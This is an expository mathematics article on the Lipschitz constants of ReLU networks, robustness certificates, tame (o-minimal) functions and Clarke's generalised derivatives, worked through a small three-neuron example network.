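# Generalised derivatives in tame optimisation and the Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks

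## Slope, Lipschitz constants and ReLU networks

The Lipschitz constant of a function is its steepest slope. For any two distinct inputs, the slope is the distance between their outputs divided by the distance between the inputs, and the constant is the largest value that this ratio can approach over all pairs. It is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he wrote down a form of the inequality in an 1864 study of Fourier series and later used it to settle when a differential equation has exactly one solution. In machine learning, the constant limits how much a small change in the input can change the output of a neural network. This matters because many trained image classifiers change their answer after alterations too small to see. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

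The Lipschitz constant of a smooth function is the size of its largest derivative. Many neural networks are not smooth because they use an operation called ReLU, whose graph has a kink at zero, where the ordinary derivative does not exist. Generalised derivatives, the best known of which is due to Frank Clarke, replace the missing slope at a kink with a set of candidate slopes. These sets do not always obey the chain rule, which both hand calculation and the software that trains networks depend on. They behave better on tame functions, a class that excludes infinite oscillation and contains every ReLU network. The theory of generalised derivatives is therefore relevant to working out how steep a given network can get.

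### Norms, dual norms and slope

A slope depends on how we measure distance. A norm assigns each vector a length. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute value. If a change to an image is limited to 0.01 in the l∞ norm, every pixel value can change by up to 0.01, whereas the same limit in the l1 norm applies to the total absolute change over all pixels.

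Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, allow any norm α on the inputs and any norm β on the outputs. Their Lipschitz constant of f over an open region X is

L(f, X) = supremum of ‖f(y) − f(x)‖_β / ‖y − x‖_α over all x ≠ y in X.

The constant is global when X is the whole space and local when X is a smaller set, such as a ball around one photograph. A local constant never exceeds the global one and may be far smaller. For example, x² has no finite global constant, but its constant on the interval from −1 to 1 is 2. Every ReLU network has a finite global constant, but Brau and colleagues point out that standard attention layers, the central component of language models, do not.

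A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure changes in its input. Let f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 4·x2, so that a step v changes the output by 3·v1 + 4·v2. Among steps of l2 length 1, the largest increase is 5, from the step (0.6, 0.8). Among steps of l1 length 1, it is 4, from (0, 1), and among steps of l∞ length 1, it is 7, from (1, 1). The Lipschitz constant of f is therefore 5 for the l2 norm, 4 for l1 and 7 for l∞.

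All three numbers are lengths of the gradient (3, 4), though not always in the norm that measures the inputs. With l1 on the inputs the answer is the l∞ norm of the gradient, with l∞ it is the l1 norm, and with l2 it is the l2 norm again. The norm that does this job for the gradient is the dual norm:

‖g‖\* = maximum of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

For a smooth function with a single output, the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, require the domain to be convex, because the proof follows the straight segment between two inputs and that segment must stay inside the domain. A similar equality holds for ReLU networks when a generalised derivative replaces the gradient.

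### What the constant certifies

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose class A leads class B by a margin m at input x, and the difference between their scores has Lipschitz constant L. A change δ to the input can shrink the lead by at most L·‖δ‖, so A stays ahead of B as long as ‖δ‖ < m/L. For example, if m = 2 and L = 10, no change with norm below 0.2 can put B ahead. Computing m/L for each rival class and taking the smallest value gives a radius within which the decision cannot change.

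Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a certifier on this test, with a separate constant for each pair of classes. The approach is attractive mainly because the constants need computing only once, after which certifying a prediction takes one run of the network and a few comparisons.

When only a Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of scores is available, and inputs and scores are measured in the same lp norm, Brau and colleagues give the radius as m/(L·2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor 2^(1/q) is again a dual norm. The difference between two scores is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has one entry 1, one entry −1 and zeros elsewhere, and the dual norm of that vector is 2^(1/q). This equals √2 for l2 and 2 for l∞. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*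 (2022) proves that this radius is the best possible when nothing is known about the network except its Lipschitz constant.

In practice the true L is rarely known, so an upper bound is used instead. The certificate remains valid, but a bound a thousand times too large gives a radius a thousand times too small, and the certificate then covers only changes too small to matter. A large margin does not guarantee a large radius. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, around one picture from the CIFAR-10 collection. The margin starts at 10.2 and reaches zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its slope averages about 146 over that distance. For the same picture, a network built to have Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

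Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate can produce false certificates. Tobler and colleagues demonstrated this on an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. They trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The two changes offset each other, so the network's true constants stayed essentially the same, but a bug made the certifier compute very small ones. It certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at l2 radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

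A small L also does not show that a network classifies well. A classifier that gives every picture the same scores, with "cat" highest, has L = 0 and an unlimited certified radius. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, and that a confidently wrong prediction can be perfectly stable. Simply scaling down the scores to reduce L does not help either, because dividing them all by 100 also divides the margin m by 100 and leaves m/L unchanged. Networks are therefore usually judged by certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

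### ReLU networks and their linear pieces

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x). A ReLU network alternates affine maps with ReLU applied to each coordinate. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Each coordinate that passes through a ReLU is a neuron. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, call a neuron active at an input if its output there is positive and inactive if its output is zero. The activation pattern is the list of these states, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive.

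Once the pattern of on and off neurons is fixed, the network is a single affine map. An on neuron passes its input through unchanged and an off neuron outputs zero, so each ReLU layer acts as a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. The network's gradient is a product of the weight matrices and these diagonal matrices. The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that these regions are convex.

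A ReLU network can compute the same affine function on neighbouring activation regions, so these regions differ from linear pieces, though the two are easy to confuse. Stargalla and colleagues show a network with six neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Only seven of the 64 conceivable activation patterns occur. Two of the seven have regions with zero area, and the network computes only three different affine functions on the other five.

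A network with three neurons and no biases is small enough to work out in full, and it will serve as the running example:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1).

The gradient for a pattern is the sum of the contributions of the neurons that are on. Neuron 1 contributes (1, 1), neuron 2 contributes (1, −1) and neuron 3 contributes −(1, 0).

| Pattern (neurons 1, 2, 3) | Interior of the region | f(x1, x2) | Gradient |
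|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | −x1 < x2 < x1 | x1 | (1, 0) |
| on, off, on | 0 < x1 < x2 | x2 | (0, 1) |
| on, off, off | 0 < −x1 < x2 | x1 + x2 | (1, 1) |
| off, on, on | 0 < x1 < −x2 | −x2 | (0, −1) |
| off, on, off | x2 < x1 < 0 | x1 − x2 | (1, −1) |
| off, off, off | x1 < x2 < −x1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, but two are missing from the table because no input produces them. For (on, on, off), both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would have to be positive. Their sum is 2·x1, so x1 would be positive too and neuron 3 would be on. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out (off, off, on).

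The boundaries between the pieces are the lines x1 + x2 = 0, x1 − x2 = 0 and x1 = 0, where some neuron's input is zero. Hanin and Rolnick quote the classical result that three lines placed at random cut the plane into 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. The running network has only six because its three lines all pass through the origin. This causes no difficulty in counting the regions, but it will matter a good deal for derivatives.

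### The layer-product bound

The simplest way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network is to bound the constant of each layer and multiply the bounds. This works because the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. The bias in an affine map Wx + b cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the map's constant under the l2 norm is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This is the spectral norm of W, which equals its largest singular value. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so its constant is 1.

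In the running network, the first layer maps a step v to (v1 + v2, v1 − v2, v1), whose squared length is 3·v1² + 2·v2². For steps of length 1, this squared length is at most 3, attained at v = (1, 0), so the layer's spectral norm is √3. The output weights (1, 1, −1) also have length √3, so the layer-product bound is √3 · √3 = 3.

We can read f as the lead of class A over class B. At the input (4, 1) the lead is 5 + 3 − 4 = 4, so the bound guarantees that class A stays ahead under any change shorter than 4/3, or about 1.33. The nearest point where the lead is zero is the origin, √17 ≈ 4.12 away, so the certificate is correct and covers about a third of the true distance.

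Part of the shortfall arises because the bound uses the worst case for each layer separately. The first layer stretches most along (1, 0), and a step in that direction changes the inputs of the three neurons in the proportions (1, 1, 1). The output layer responds most to changes in the proportions (1, 1, −1), so no single step can produce the largest effect in both layers.

The losses multiply with more layers. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite experiments in which the layer product overshot by factors from 100 to more than 10^20. Their simplest illustration is a chain of two neurons, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product of the layer constants is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0.

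The bound also depends on which weights are used to represent the function. Because ReLU(x)/10 equals ReLU(x/10), dividing a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Doing this to neuron 1 of the running network raises the layer product from 3 to about 16.3 and lowers the certified radius at (4, 1) from 1.33 to about 0.24. Kuang and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the bound arbitrarily large for any ReLU network.

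They found that the bound can still be useful during training. When they kept the layer product small throughout training and replaced ReLU with a pair of sine and cosine functions, their networks matched or beat those from more elaborate methods on most of their tests. For an already-trained ReLU network, though, the layer product is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant but may be a poor estimate of it.

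The table of gradients omits the three lines where the pieces meet, although it records the slope of every piece and so seems to offer a more direct route. Along the upper half of the line x1 = 0, the gradient is (1, 1) just to the left, (0, 1) just to the right, and undefined on the line itself. Random inputs almost never land on a kink, but the straight path between two inputs can run along one, and an optimisation method may stop at one. Software still has to return a value there, and PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, as Jordan and Dimakis note. Other values between 0 and 1 are equally justified, but the choice can change the computed gradient. At the origin, all three neurons are at their kinks. Assigning slope 1 to the first two and slope 0 to the third reproduces the impossible pattern (on, on, off) and gives the gradient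 (2, 0), which is longer than any in the table. This raises the question of which derivative to use at a kink.

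## What makes a function tame

How well the slopes near a kink describe the kink itself depends on how irregular the function can be around it. In a ReLU network, the kinks lie along finitely many flat boundaries, and the function is affine between them. At the other extreme, some Lipschitz functions have kinks so densely packed that their Clarke derivative is almost useless. Tame functions avoid that extreme because they always break up into finitely many smooth pieces. Unlike the pieces of a ReLU network, these can be curved and can involve exponentials and logarithms.

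### Semialgebraic sets and functions

The simplest tame sets are the semialgebraic ones. A subset of Rⁿ is semialgebraic if it consists of the points that satisfy some finite combination of polynomial equations and inequalities, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The disc x² + y² ≤ 1 is an example. A function f is semialgebraic if its graph, the set of points (x, f(x)), is semialgebraic. Every polynomial is semialgebraic, and so is √(1 − x²), because y = √(1 − x²) exactly when x² + y² = 1 and y ≥ 0.

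ReLU is semialgebraic too, since y = ReLU(x) exactly when

y·(y − x) = 0, y ≥ x and y ≥ 0.

The equation has two solutions, y = 0 and y = x, and the inequalities rule out the smaller one. At x = 3, the solution y = 0 violates y ≥ x, and at x = −3, the solution y = −3 violates y ≥ 0.

Every semialgebraic subset of the real line is a finite union of points and intervals. Coste (1999) explains why in the lecture notes *An Introduction to O-minimal Geometry*. The polynomials that describe such a set have finitely many roots, and none of them changes sign between one root and the next, so each gap between roots lies entirely inside the set or entirely outside it.

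In higher dimensions the main tool is the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, which Alfred Tarski proved in 1930 and Abraham Seidenberg later found independently. If we drop one coordinate from every point of a semialgebraic subset of Rⁿ⁺¹, the resulting subset of Rⁿ is also semialgebraic. For example, dropping x from the triples (b, c, x) with x² + b·x + c = 0 leaves the pairs (b, c) for which the quadratic has a real root, which are the pairs with b² − 4c ≥ 0. This replaces a condition that began "there is an x such that" with a polynomial inequality in b and c alone. By the theorem, we can always eliminate a variable in this way, however many polynomials and variables are involved.

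It follows that compositions of semialgebraic functions are semialgebraic. Suppose f and g are semialgebraic functions of one variable. Then z = g(f(x)) exactly when there is a y with y = f(x) and z = g(y). The triples (x, y, z) that meet both conditions form a semialgebraic set, because each condition is semialgebraic. Dropping y from these triples leaves the graph of the composition, which is semialgebraic by the theorem. The same argument works for functions of several variables. Since affine maps and ReLU are semialgebraic, every ReLU network is semialgebraic too.

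For the running network, a point (x1, x2, y) lies on the graph exactly when there are numbers h1, h2 and h3 with

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h3 = ReLU(x1) and y = h1 + h2 − h3.

Replacing each ReLU with its polynomial description gives four equations and six inequalities in six variables. Eliminating h1, h2 and h3 recovers the network's six affine pieces. Some methods for bounding Lipschitz constants skip the elimination and optimise over the polynomial description directly.

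Semialgebraic geometry is enough for ReLU networks trained with squared error, as *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) points out, but it does not cover exponentials. A semialgebraic function of one variable that is not eventually zero must behave like c·t^q for large t, with q a rational number, and eᵗ grows faster than any power. Softplus, the smooth approximation log(1 + eᵗ) to ReLU, is not semialgebraic either, because it shrinks like eᵗ as t goes to minus infinity. Tarski's question of whether the theory could be extended to include the exponential function led to a more general notion of tameness.

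### O-minimal structures

Lou van den Dries approached Tarski's problem in 1984 by turning the useful properties of semialgebraic sets into axioms. Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects*. Anand Pillay and Charles Steinhorn then developed much of the basic theory and coined the name "o-minimal", where the "o" stands for "order".

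An o-minimal structure consists of a collection Sₙ of subsets of Rⁿ for each n. The sets in these collections are the definable sets, and in Coste's version they satisfy five axioms:

1. Unions, intersections and complements of definable sets are definable: if A and B are in Sₙ, so are A ∪ B, A ∩ B and Rⁿ \ A.
2. Products of definable sets are definable: if A is in Sₘ and B is in Sₙ, then A × B is in Sₘ₊ₙ.
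3. Dropping a coordinate keeps a set definable: if A is in Sₙ₊₁ and π(x1, …, xₙ₊₁) = (x1, …, xₙ), then π(A) is in Sₙ.
4. Zero sets of polynomials are definable: for every polynomial P in n variables, {x : P(x) = 0} is in Sₙ.
5. The definable subsets of the line are exactly the finite unions of points and open intervals, where an interval may extend to infinity: S₁ contains these sets and no others.

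The first four axioms only require the structure to contain certain sets, so the collection of all subsets of every Rⁿ satisfies them. Only axiom 5 excludes any sets, such as the set of integers, which has infinitely many isolated points. Although axiom 5 applies directly only to subsets of R, it limits definable sets in every dimension. If a straight line crossed a definable set at infinitely many separate places, then by the other axioms those crossings would give a definable subset of R that violates axiom 5.

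A function is definable if its graph is a definable set. Compositions of definable functions are definable, by the same proof as for semialgebraic functions but with axiom 3 in place of the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem. More generally, any condition built from definable sets with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all" describes a definable set. The definition of a derivative as a limit has this form, so the derivative of a definable function is definable where it exists, and the set of points where it does not exist is also definable. The variables in such a condition must range over definable sets. Coste illustrates this with the set of pairs (x, y) such that y = n·x for some natural number n. This set is not definable, because its slice at x = 1 is the set of natural numbers.

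The sine function on the whole line is not definable in any o-minimal structure, because it has infinitely many isolated zeros, one at each multiple of π. The function sin(1/t) for t between 0 and 1 is not definable either, because its zeros 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on accumulate at 0. Coste uses the graph of sin(1/t) to illustrate the "monsters" that o-minimality rules out. In an o-minimal structure, the frontier of a nonempty definable set always has lower dimension than the set. Taking the closure of this graph adds the vertical segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1), so its frontier has the same dimension as the graph. The closure is also connected, yet no continuous path inside it leads from the segment to the graph.

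Alexander Grothendieck called for a "tame topology" without such pathologies in his *Esquisse d'un Programme*. Bierstone and Milman, in *Subanalytic Geometry*, credit van den Dries with suggesting that o-minimal structures make this idea precise. They also study classes of sets that are algebraically or analytically well behaved but may not satisfy the o-minimality axioms.

Tame usually means definable in some o-minimal structure. *Generic identifiability and second-order sufficiency in tame convex optimization* (2009) mentions a looser convention, in which a set is tame if its intersection with every ball is definable. The sine function on the whole real line is tame in this looser sense because it oscillates only finitely often on any bounded interval. The two usages agree on bounded sets.

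### Which activation functions are definable

The smallest structure that satisfies these axioms consists of the semialgebraic sets and is usually written R_alg. We can try to enlarge it by adding a function, but the axioms then require us to include every set that can be defined using that function. The hard part is proving that none of these new sets is a forbidden subset of the line.

One enlargement, R_an, adds functions that are analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series) on a box around the origin and zero outside it. It contains sine on the interval from 0 to 2π, but not on the whole line. Van den Dries noticed in 1986 that R_an is o-minimal, which follows easily from a theorem Andrei Gabrielov proved in 1968. R_an does not contain the exponential function on the whole line, because its functions grow no faster than polynomials.

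A different enlargement, R_exp, adds eᵗ for all real t, and Alex Wilkie proved that it is o-minimal. It contains softplus, because y = log(1 + eᵗ) exactly when eʸ = 1 + eᵗ. It also contains tanh, because y = tanh(t) exactly when y·(e²ᵗ + 1) = e²ᵗ − 1.

GELU, the activation function that OpenAI adopted for its GPT models, requires a still larger structure. Its formula uses the error function erf(t), a constant times the integral of e^(−s²) from 0 to t. Van den Dries and Chris Miller proved that R_an and R_exp together generate an o-minimal structure, but that structure does not contain erf, because none of the functions in it behaves like erf at infinity.

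Patrick Speissegger showed how to extend any o-minimal structure to one that also contains the solutions of certain differential equations, called Pfaffian equations. In the extended structure, integrating a continuous definable function of one variable gives another definable function. Extending R_alg in this way gives R_Pfaff, which contains GELU. Integrating 1/t gives the logarithm, whose inverse is the exponential. Composing the exponential with −t² and integrating gives erf, and adding and multiplying functions already obtained gives GELU. The construction cannot extend to all differential equations, since sine solves y″ + y = 0 and is not definable in any o-minimal structure.

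| Activation function | Formula | R_alg | R_exp | R_Pfaff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | yes | yes | yes |
| Softplus | log(1 + eᵗ) | no | yes | yes |
| Tanh | (e²ᵗ − 1)/(e²ᵗ + 1) | no | yes | yes |
| GELU | (t/2)·(1 + erf(t/√2)) | no | no | yes |

Bareilles and colleagues point out that a composition of tame functions is guaranteed to be tame only when all the functions are definable in the same o-minimal structure. This condition is often omitted. Olivier Le Gal constructed an o-minimal structure containing a function h such that any structure containing both h and R_an has a definable subset of the line with infinitely many separate pieces, and so is not o-minimal. There is therefore no largest o-minimal structure. Networks built from the four functions in the table avoid the problem because R_Pfaff contains all of them. *An Inertial Newton Algorithm for Deep Learning* (Castera,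 Bolte and colleagues, 2019) avoids it by fixing one structure in advance and calling only its sets and functions tame.

From a survey of 400 activation functions, Bareilles and colleagues estimate that roughly 89% are definable in one of the standard structures. Another 5% involve fractional derivatives, and their status depends partly on how freely an extra parameter can vary. The remaining 6% use sine or cosine on the whole line, as in cos(z) − z, and are not definable in any o-minimal structure. The sine-and-cosine networks of Kuang and colleagues fall into this last group, but they become definable if their inputs stay within a fixed bounded region, because sine and cosine on a bounded interval belong to R_an. The estimate weights obscure functions the same as ReLU, so it probably understates the share of networks in use that are tame.

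### Finitely many smooth pieces

For functions of one variable, the central result is the monotonicity theorem. If f is definable on an interval (a, b), there are finitely many points a = a0 < a1 < … < ak = b such that, on each interval between neighbouring points, f is continuous and either constant, strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. So f has at most finitely many discontinuities, and it switches between rising, falling and staying level at most finitely many times.

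The theorem also applies to Lipschitz constants. The l2 Lipschitz constant of a definable function on an open ball with a fixed centre is a definable function of the ball's radius, as long as it is finite, so it can jump at only finitely many radii. For the running network and balls centred at (4, 1), the constant is 1 up to radius 4. Larger balls cross the line x1 = 0 and reach the piece with gradient (1, 1), so the constant jumps to √2 and stays there.

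A definable function of one variable is also differentiable at all but finitely many points. Bareilles and colleagues give a short proof. The monotonicity theorem reduces the problem to monotone functions, and Henri Lebesgue proved in 1904 that such functions are differentiable except on a set of total length zero. This set is definable, so it is a finite union of points and intervals. Since its length is zero, it contains no interval, so it is finite.

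Tameness also ensures that the slopes near a point indicate the slope at that point. This can fail for a function that isn't tame, such as f(t) = t²·sin(1/t) with f(0) = 0. The slope at 0 is 0, because f(t)/t = t·sin(1/t) tends to 0. But the derivative at other points is 2t·sin(1/t) − cos(1/t), which keeps swinging between values near −1 and 1 as t approaches 0. For a definable function f, whenever (f(t) − f(0))/t approaches a finite limit as t decreases to 0, the derivative f′(t) approaches the same limit. Jérôme Bolte, Aris Daniilidis and Adrian Lewis proved this version of the result in 2009. It matters for Clarke's derivative, which is constructed entirely from slopes at nearby points.

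With several variables, the exceptional points can form curves or surfaces, but they never fill a region. Coste proves that a definable function on an open subset of Rⁿ is smooth, to any chosen finite order, outside a definable set of dimension less than n. Rademacher's theorem gives a weaker result for an arbitrary Lipschitz function: the points where it is not differentiable have total volume zero. Those points can still be dense. For example, if q1, q2, q3, … lists the rational numbers between 0 and 1, then the sum of the functions |x − qk|/2ᵏ has Lipschitz constant at most 1 and a kink at each of these rationals. The kinks of a definable function cannot be dense in this way, and almost every point has a neighbourhood on which the function is smooth to the chosen order.

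The proof splits the space into cells, one coordinate at a time. For the running network, we first divide the x1 axis into the negative numbers, zero and the positive numbers. Above the positive numbers, the lines x2 = x1 and x2 = −x1 separate three open sectors, which gives five cells, and the same happens above the negative numbers. Above x1 = 0 there are two vertical rays and the origin. The 13 cells are therefore six sectors, six rays and one point, and the network is affine on each.

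These cells also form a stratification, a division into finitely many connected smooth pieces, called strata, in which the frontier of each piece is a union of other pieces. The frontier of a sector, for instance, consists of two rays and the origin. On the upper ray of the line x1 = 0, the network equals x2, so its slope along the ray is 1. The gradients on either side, (1, 1) and (0, 1), both give this slope and differ only in the direction across the ray. This agreement along the strata makes a chain rule possible for tame functions.

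Ta Lê Loi proved that every definable function has a stratification in which the function is smooth to any chosen finite order on each piece and the pieces also satisfy a condition where they meet. Where a larger piece meets a smaller one, each tangent direction of the smaller piece must nearly match one of the larger piece, with a mismatch of at most a constant times the distance between the points compared. This always holds in the plane but can fail in three dimensions, as Bareilles and colleagues show with the surface y² + z³ = x²z², which folds along the x-axis. If the axis is one piece and the rest of the surface is another, the mismatch between (0.01, 0, 0) on the axis and (0.01, 0, 0.0001) on the surface is about 0.02. That is 200 times the distance between the points, and the ratio grows without limit towards the origin. Making the origin a separate piece restores the condition.

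Finiteness also holds uniformly over families of definable sets. Coste shows that if a definable family of sets depends on parameters, one number bounds how many connected components any member can have. If we treat the weights of a tanh classifier with a fixed architecture as the parameters, the number of separate regions of the input space that the network can assign to one class has a single bound that holds for all weights.

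### Tame optimisation and its limits

In the abstract of a talk called *Tame optimization*, Ioffe (2007) wrote that the theory of nonsmooth functions had always needed a class of "good" objects, broad enough to include the kinks and jumps that occur in practice but without the pathologies that nonsmooth functions can have. Tame sets and functions seemed to him ideal, and he made the case at length in *An Invitation to Tame Optimization* (2009). Much of their appeal is that definable functions remain definable under almost every operation that optimisers use, including minimising over some of the variables.

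Ioffe credited the first direct application to Luis Graña Drummond and Ya'acov Peterzil, who studied semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. Many algorithms for these problems follow a curve called the central path as a parameter μ shrinks to zero. The question was whether the path converges to a single point or might oscillate for ever. If the problem is definable, so is the path, and by the monotonicity theorem each coordinate has a limit, possibly infinite. If the path stays bounded as μ shrinks, these limits are finite and the path converges.

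More familiar assumptions, such as smoothness and convexity, do not cover neural networks. Bareilles and colleagues point out that −ReLU, which appears in the running network, is neither smooth nor convex and also violates the usual weaker forms of convexity. Some restriction is still necessary. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2020) note in *Subgradient methods under weak convexity and tame geometry* that the subgradient method, the nonsmooth version of gradient descent, may fail to find any critical point of a general Lipschitz function. They describe tame functions as a "virtually exhaustive" class without such pathologies.

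Tameness is so general that it does not guarantee fast convergence on its own. Davis and Drusvyatskiy compare tame functions with weakly convex ones, which become convex when we add a large enough multiple of ‖x‖². For a weakly convex function, the subgradient method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to come within a tolerance ε of satisfying a suitable test for a critical point. For tame functions, the results they survey describe only what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. Exact algorithms are also not known for every tame problem. Tarski's work provides an algorithm for deciding any statement about polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, but Bareilles and colleagues list the corresponding problem with exponentials as open.

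Tameness does not guarantee that a function has few smooth pieces. The axioms don't distinguish a function with 10³⁰ pieces from one with two. Binyamini, Novikov and Zak (2022), in *Sharply o-minimal structures and sharp cellular decomposition*, study a narrower class of structures that does provide explicit bounds. Each definable set comes with two whole numbers, its format and degree, which limit how complicated the set can be. They play roles similar to the number of variables and the degree of a polynomial. According to *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026), the bounds often greatly exceed the true number of pieces, because the same formula has to cover every set in a very large and varied collection.

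A tame function may not have a finite Lipschitz constant. The square root is semialgebraic on the interval from 0 to 1, but its slope grows without limit near 0. Clarke's derivative in its standard form therefore requires the separate assumption that the function has a finite Lipschitz constant near each point, which ReLU networks always satisfy.

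## Clarke's generalised derivative

Clarke's derivative replaces the missing slope at a kink with slopes from around it. This works only if ordinary derivatives exist near every kink and stay bounded, and a finite Lipschitz constant guarantees both. Hans Rademacher proved in 1919 that if a function f from an open subset of Rⁿ to Rᵐ has a finite Lipschitz constant, then f is differentiable everywhere except on a set of n-dimensional volume zero. A set of volume zero contains no ball, so every kink has points arbitrarily close to it where f is differentiable. The derivatives at those points are bounded because they are limits of slopes between pairs of points, and no such slope exceeds the Lipschitz constant.

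The Lipschitz constant only needs to be finite on some small ball around each point. Functions with this weaker property, such as x² on the whole line, are called locally Lipschitz.

### Limits of nearby gradients

Clarke (1975), in *Generalized gradients and applications*, developed the theory for functions with a single output. The Clarke subdifferential of such a function at x is

∂f(x) = conv { lim ∇f(xₖ) : xₖ → x, with f differentiable at every xₖ }.

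Here conv denotes the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of a set's points. To compute ∂f(x), we find every possible limit of the gradients as the points converge to x, and then take all weighted averages of those limits.

The slope of |x| is −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, so its only limits at 0 are −1 and 1, and the Clarke subdifferential there is [−1, 1]. For ReLU the limits at 0 are 0 and 1, which gives [0, 1], and for −ReLU they are 0 and −1, which gives [−1, 0]. The function max(x, y) has gradient (1, 0) where x > y and (0, 1) where x < y. At each point of the diagonal x = y, its Clarke subdifferential is the segment between these two vectors.

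A ReLU network has finitely many affine pieces, so its Clarke subdifferential at x is the convex hull of the gradients of the pieces that touch x. In the running example, the subdifferential on the upper half of the line x1 = 0 is the segment between (0, 1) and (1, 1).

All six pieces touch the origin. Four of their gradients, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, −1), are the corners of the rectangle [0, 1] × [−1, 1], and the other two, (0, 0) and (1, 0), lie on its edges. The Clarke subdifferential at the origin is therefore this rectangle. It does not contain (2, 0), the vector from the impossible pattern (on, on, off).

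### Slopes in a given direction

For functions with a single output there is an equivalent definition that does not mention gradients. Clarke's generalised directional derivative of f at x in the direction v is

f°(x; v) = lim sup of [f(y + t·v) − f(y)] / t as y → x and t ↓ 0.

This is the steepest slope in the direction v that short steps can approach when they start anywhere near x. The Clarke subdifferential is then the set of vectors that never exceed it:

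∂f(x) = { g : g·v ≤ f°(x; v) for every v }.

Conversely, f°(x; v) is the largest value of g·v over all g in ∂f(x). In *Generalized Jacobian for Functions with Infinite Dimensional Range and Domain*, Páles and Zeidan use the directional version for infinite-dimensional spaces, where volume and Rademacher's theorem are unavailable.

The definition in Clarke's own Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, *Clarke generalized derivative*, misprints lim sup as lim inf. With lim inf, f(x) = |x| would have f°(0; v) = −|v|, and no number g would satisfy g·v ≤ −|v| for both v = 1 and v = −1.

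The ordinary directional derivative f′(x; v) uses only steps that start at x, and it can be smaller than f°(x; v). At 0, the slope of −ReLU to the right is −1. But a short step to the right that starts and ends below zero has slope 0, so f°(0; 1) = 0. The running network behaves similarly at the origin in the direction (1, 1). There f(t, t) = t, so the slope from the origin is 1. Steps in the same direction from nearby points on the piece with gradient (1, 1) have slope 2, and f° is 2.

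A function is regular at x if f′(x; v) exists and equals f°(x; v) in every direction v. Convex functions such as |x|, ReLU and max(x, y) are regular everywhere. As Bareilles and colleagues note, −ReLU is not regular at 0, and this is the main reason Clarke's calculus is awkward for neural networks. Any network with a negative weight after a ReLU contains such a function.

### Functions with several outputs

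*On the Inverse Function Theorem* (Clarke, 1976) extended the gradient-based definition to functions F with several outputs. The Clarke Jacobian ∂F(x) is the convex hull of all limits of Jacobian matrices taken at points that approach x and where F is differentiable.

Clarke wanted to know when a function with kinks has an inverse. His theorem applies to maps from Rⁿ to Rⁿ. If every matrix in ∂F(x) is invertible, then F has an inverse near x with a finite Lipschitz constant. One of his examples is

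F(x, y) = (|x| + y, 2x + |y|).

Away from the axes, the Jacobian has rows (±1, 1) and (2, ±1). At the origin, the Clarke Jacobian consists of all matrices with rows (s, 1) and (2, t), where s and t lie between −1 and 1. The determinant s·t − 2 lies between −3 and −1, so all these matrices are invertible and, by the theorem, F has an inverse near the origin. In general, checking only the ordinary Jacobians is not enough. For example, |x| has slope −1 or 1 wherever it is differentiable, and both slopes are nonzero, but |x| has no inverse near 0. Its Clarke Jacobian at 0 is the convex hull [−1, 1], which contains 0, so the theorem does not apply.

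The Clarke Jacobian also shows which slopes occur together. Let F(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)). Its derivative is (1, 0) for positive x and (0, −1) for negative x, so its Clarke Jacobian at 0 is the segment between these vectors. Combining the Clarke subdifferentials of the two outputs in every possible way would give the whole square [0, 1] × [−1, 0]. This square contains (0, 0), which would mean that neither output is changing, although at least one always is.

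### Other subdifferentials

Several other generalised derivatives have similar names and notation. *On subdifferential chain rule of matrix factorization and beyond* (2024) defines the Fréchet, limiting and Clarke versions. All three equal the convex subdifferential when the function is convex, but they differ for −ReLU.

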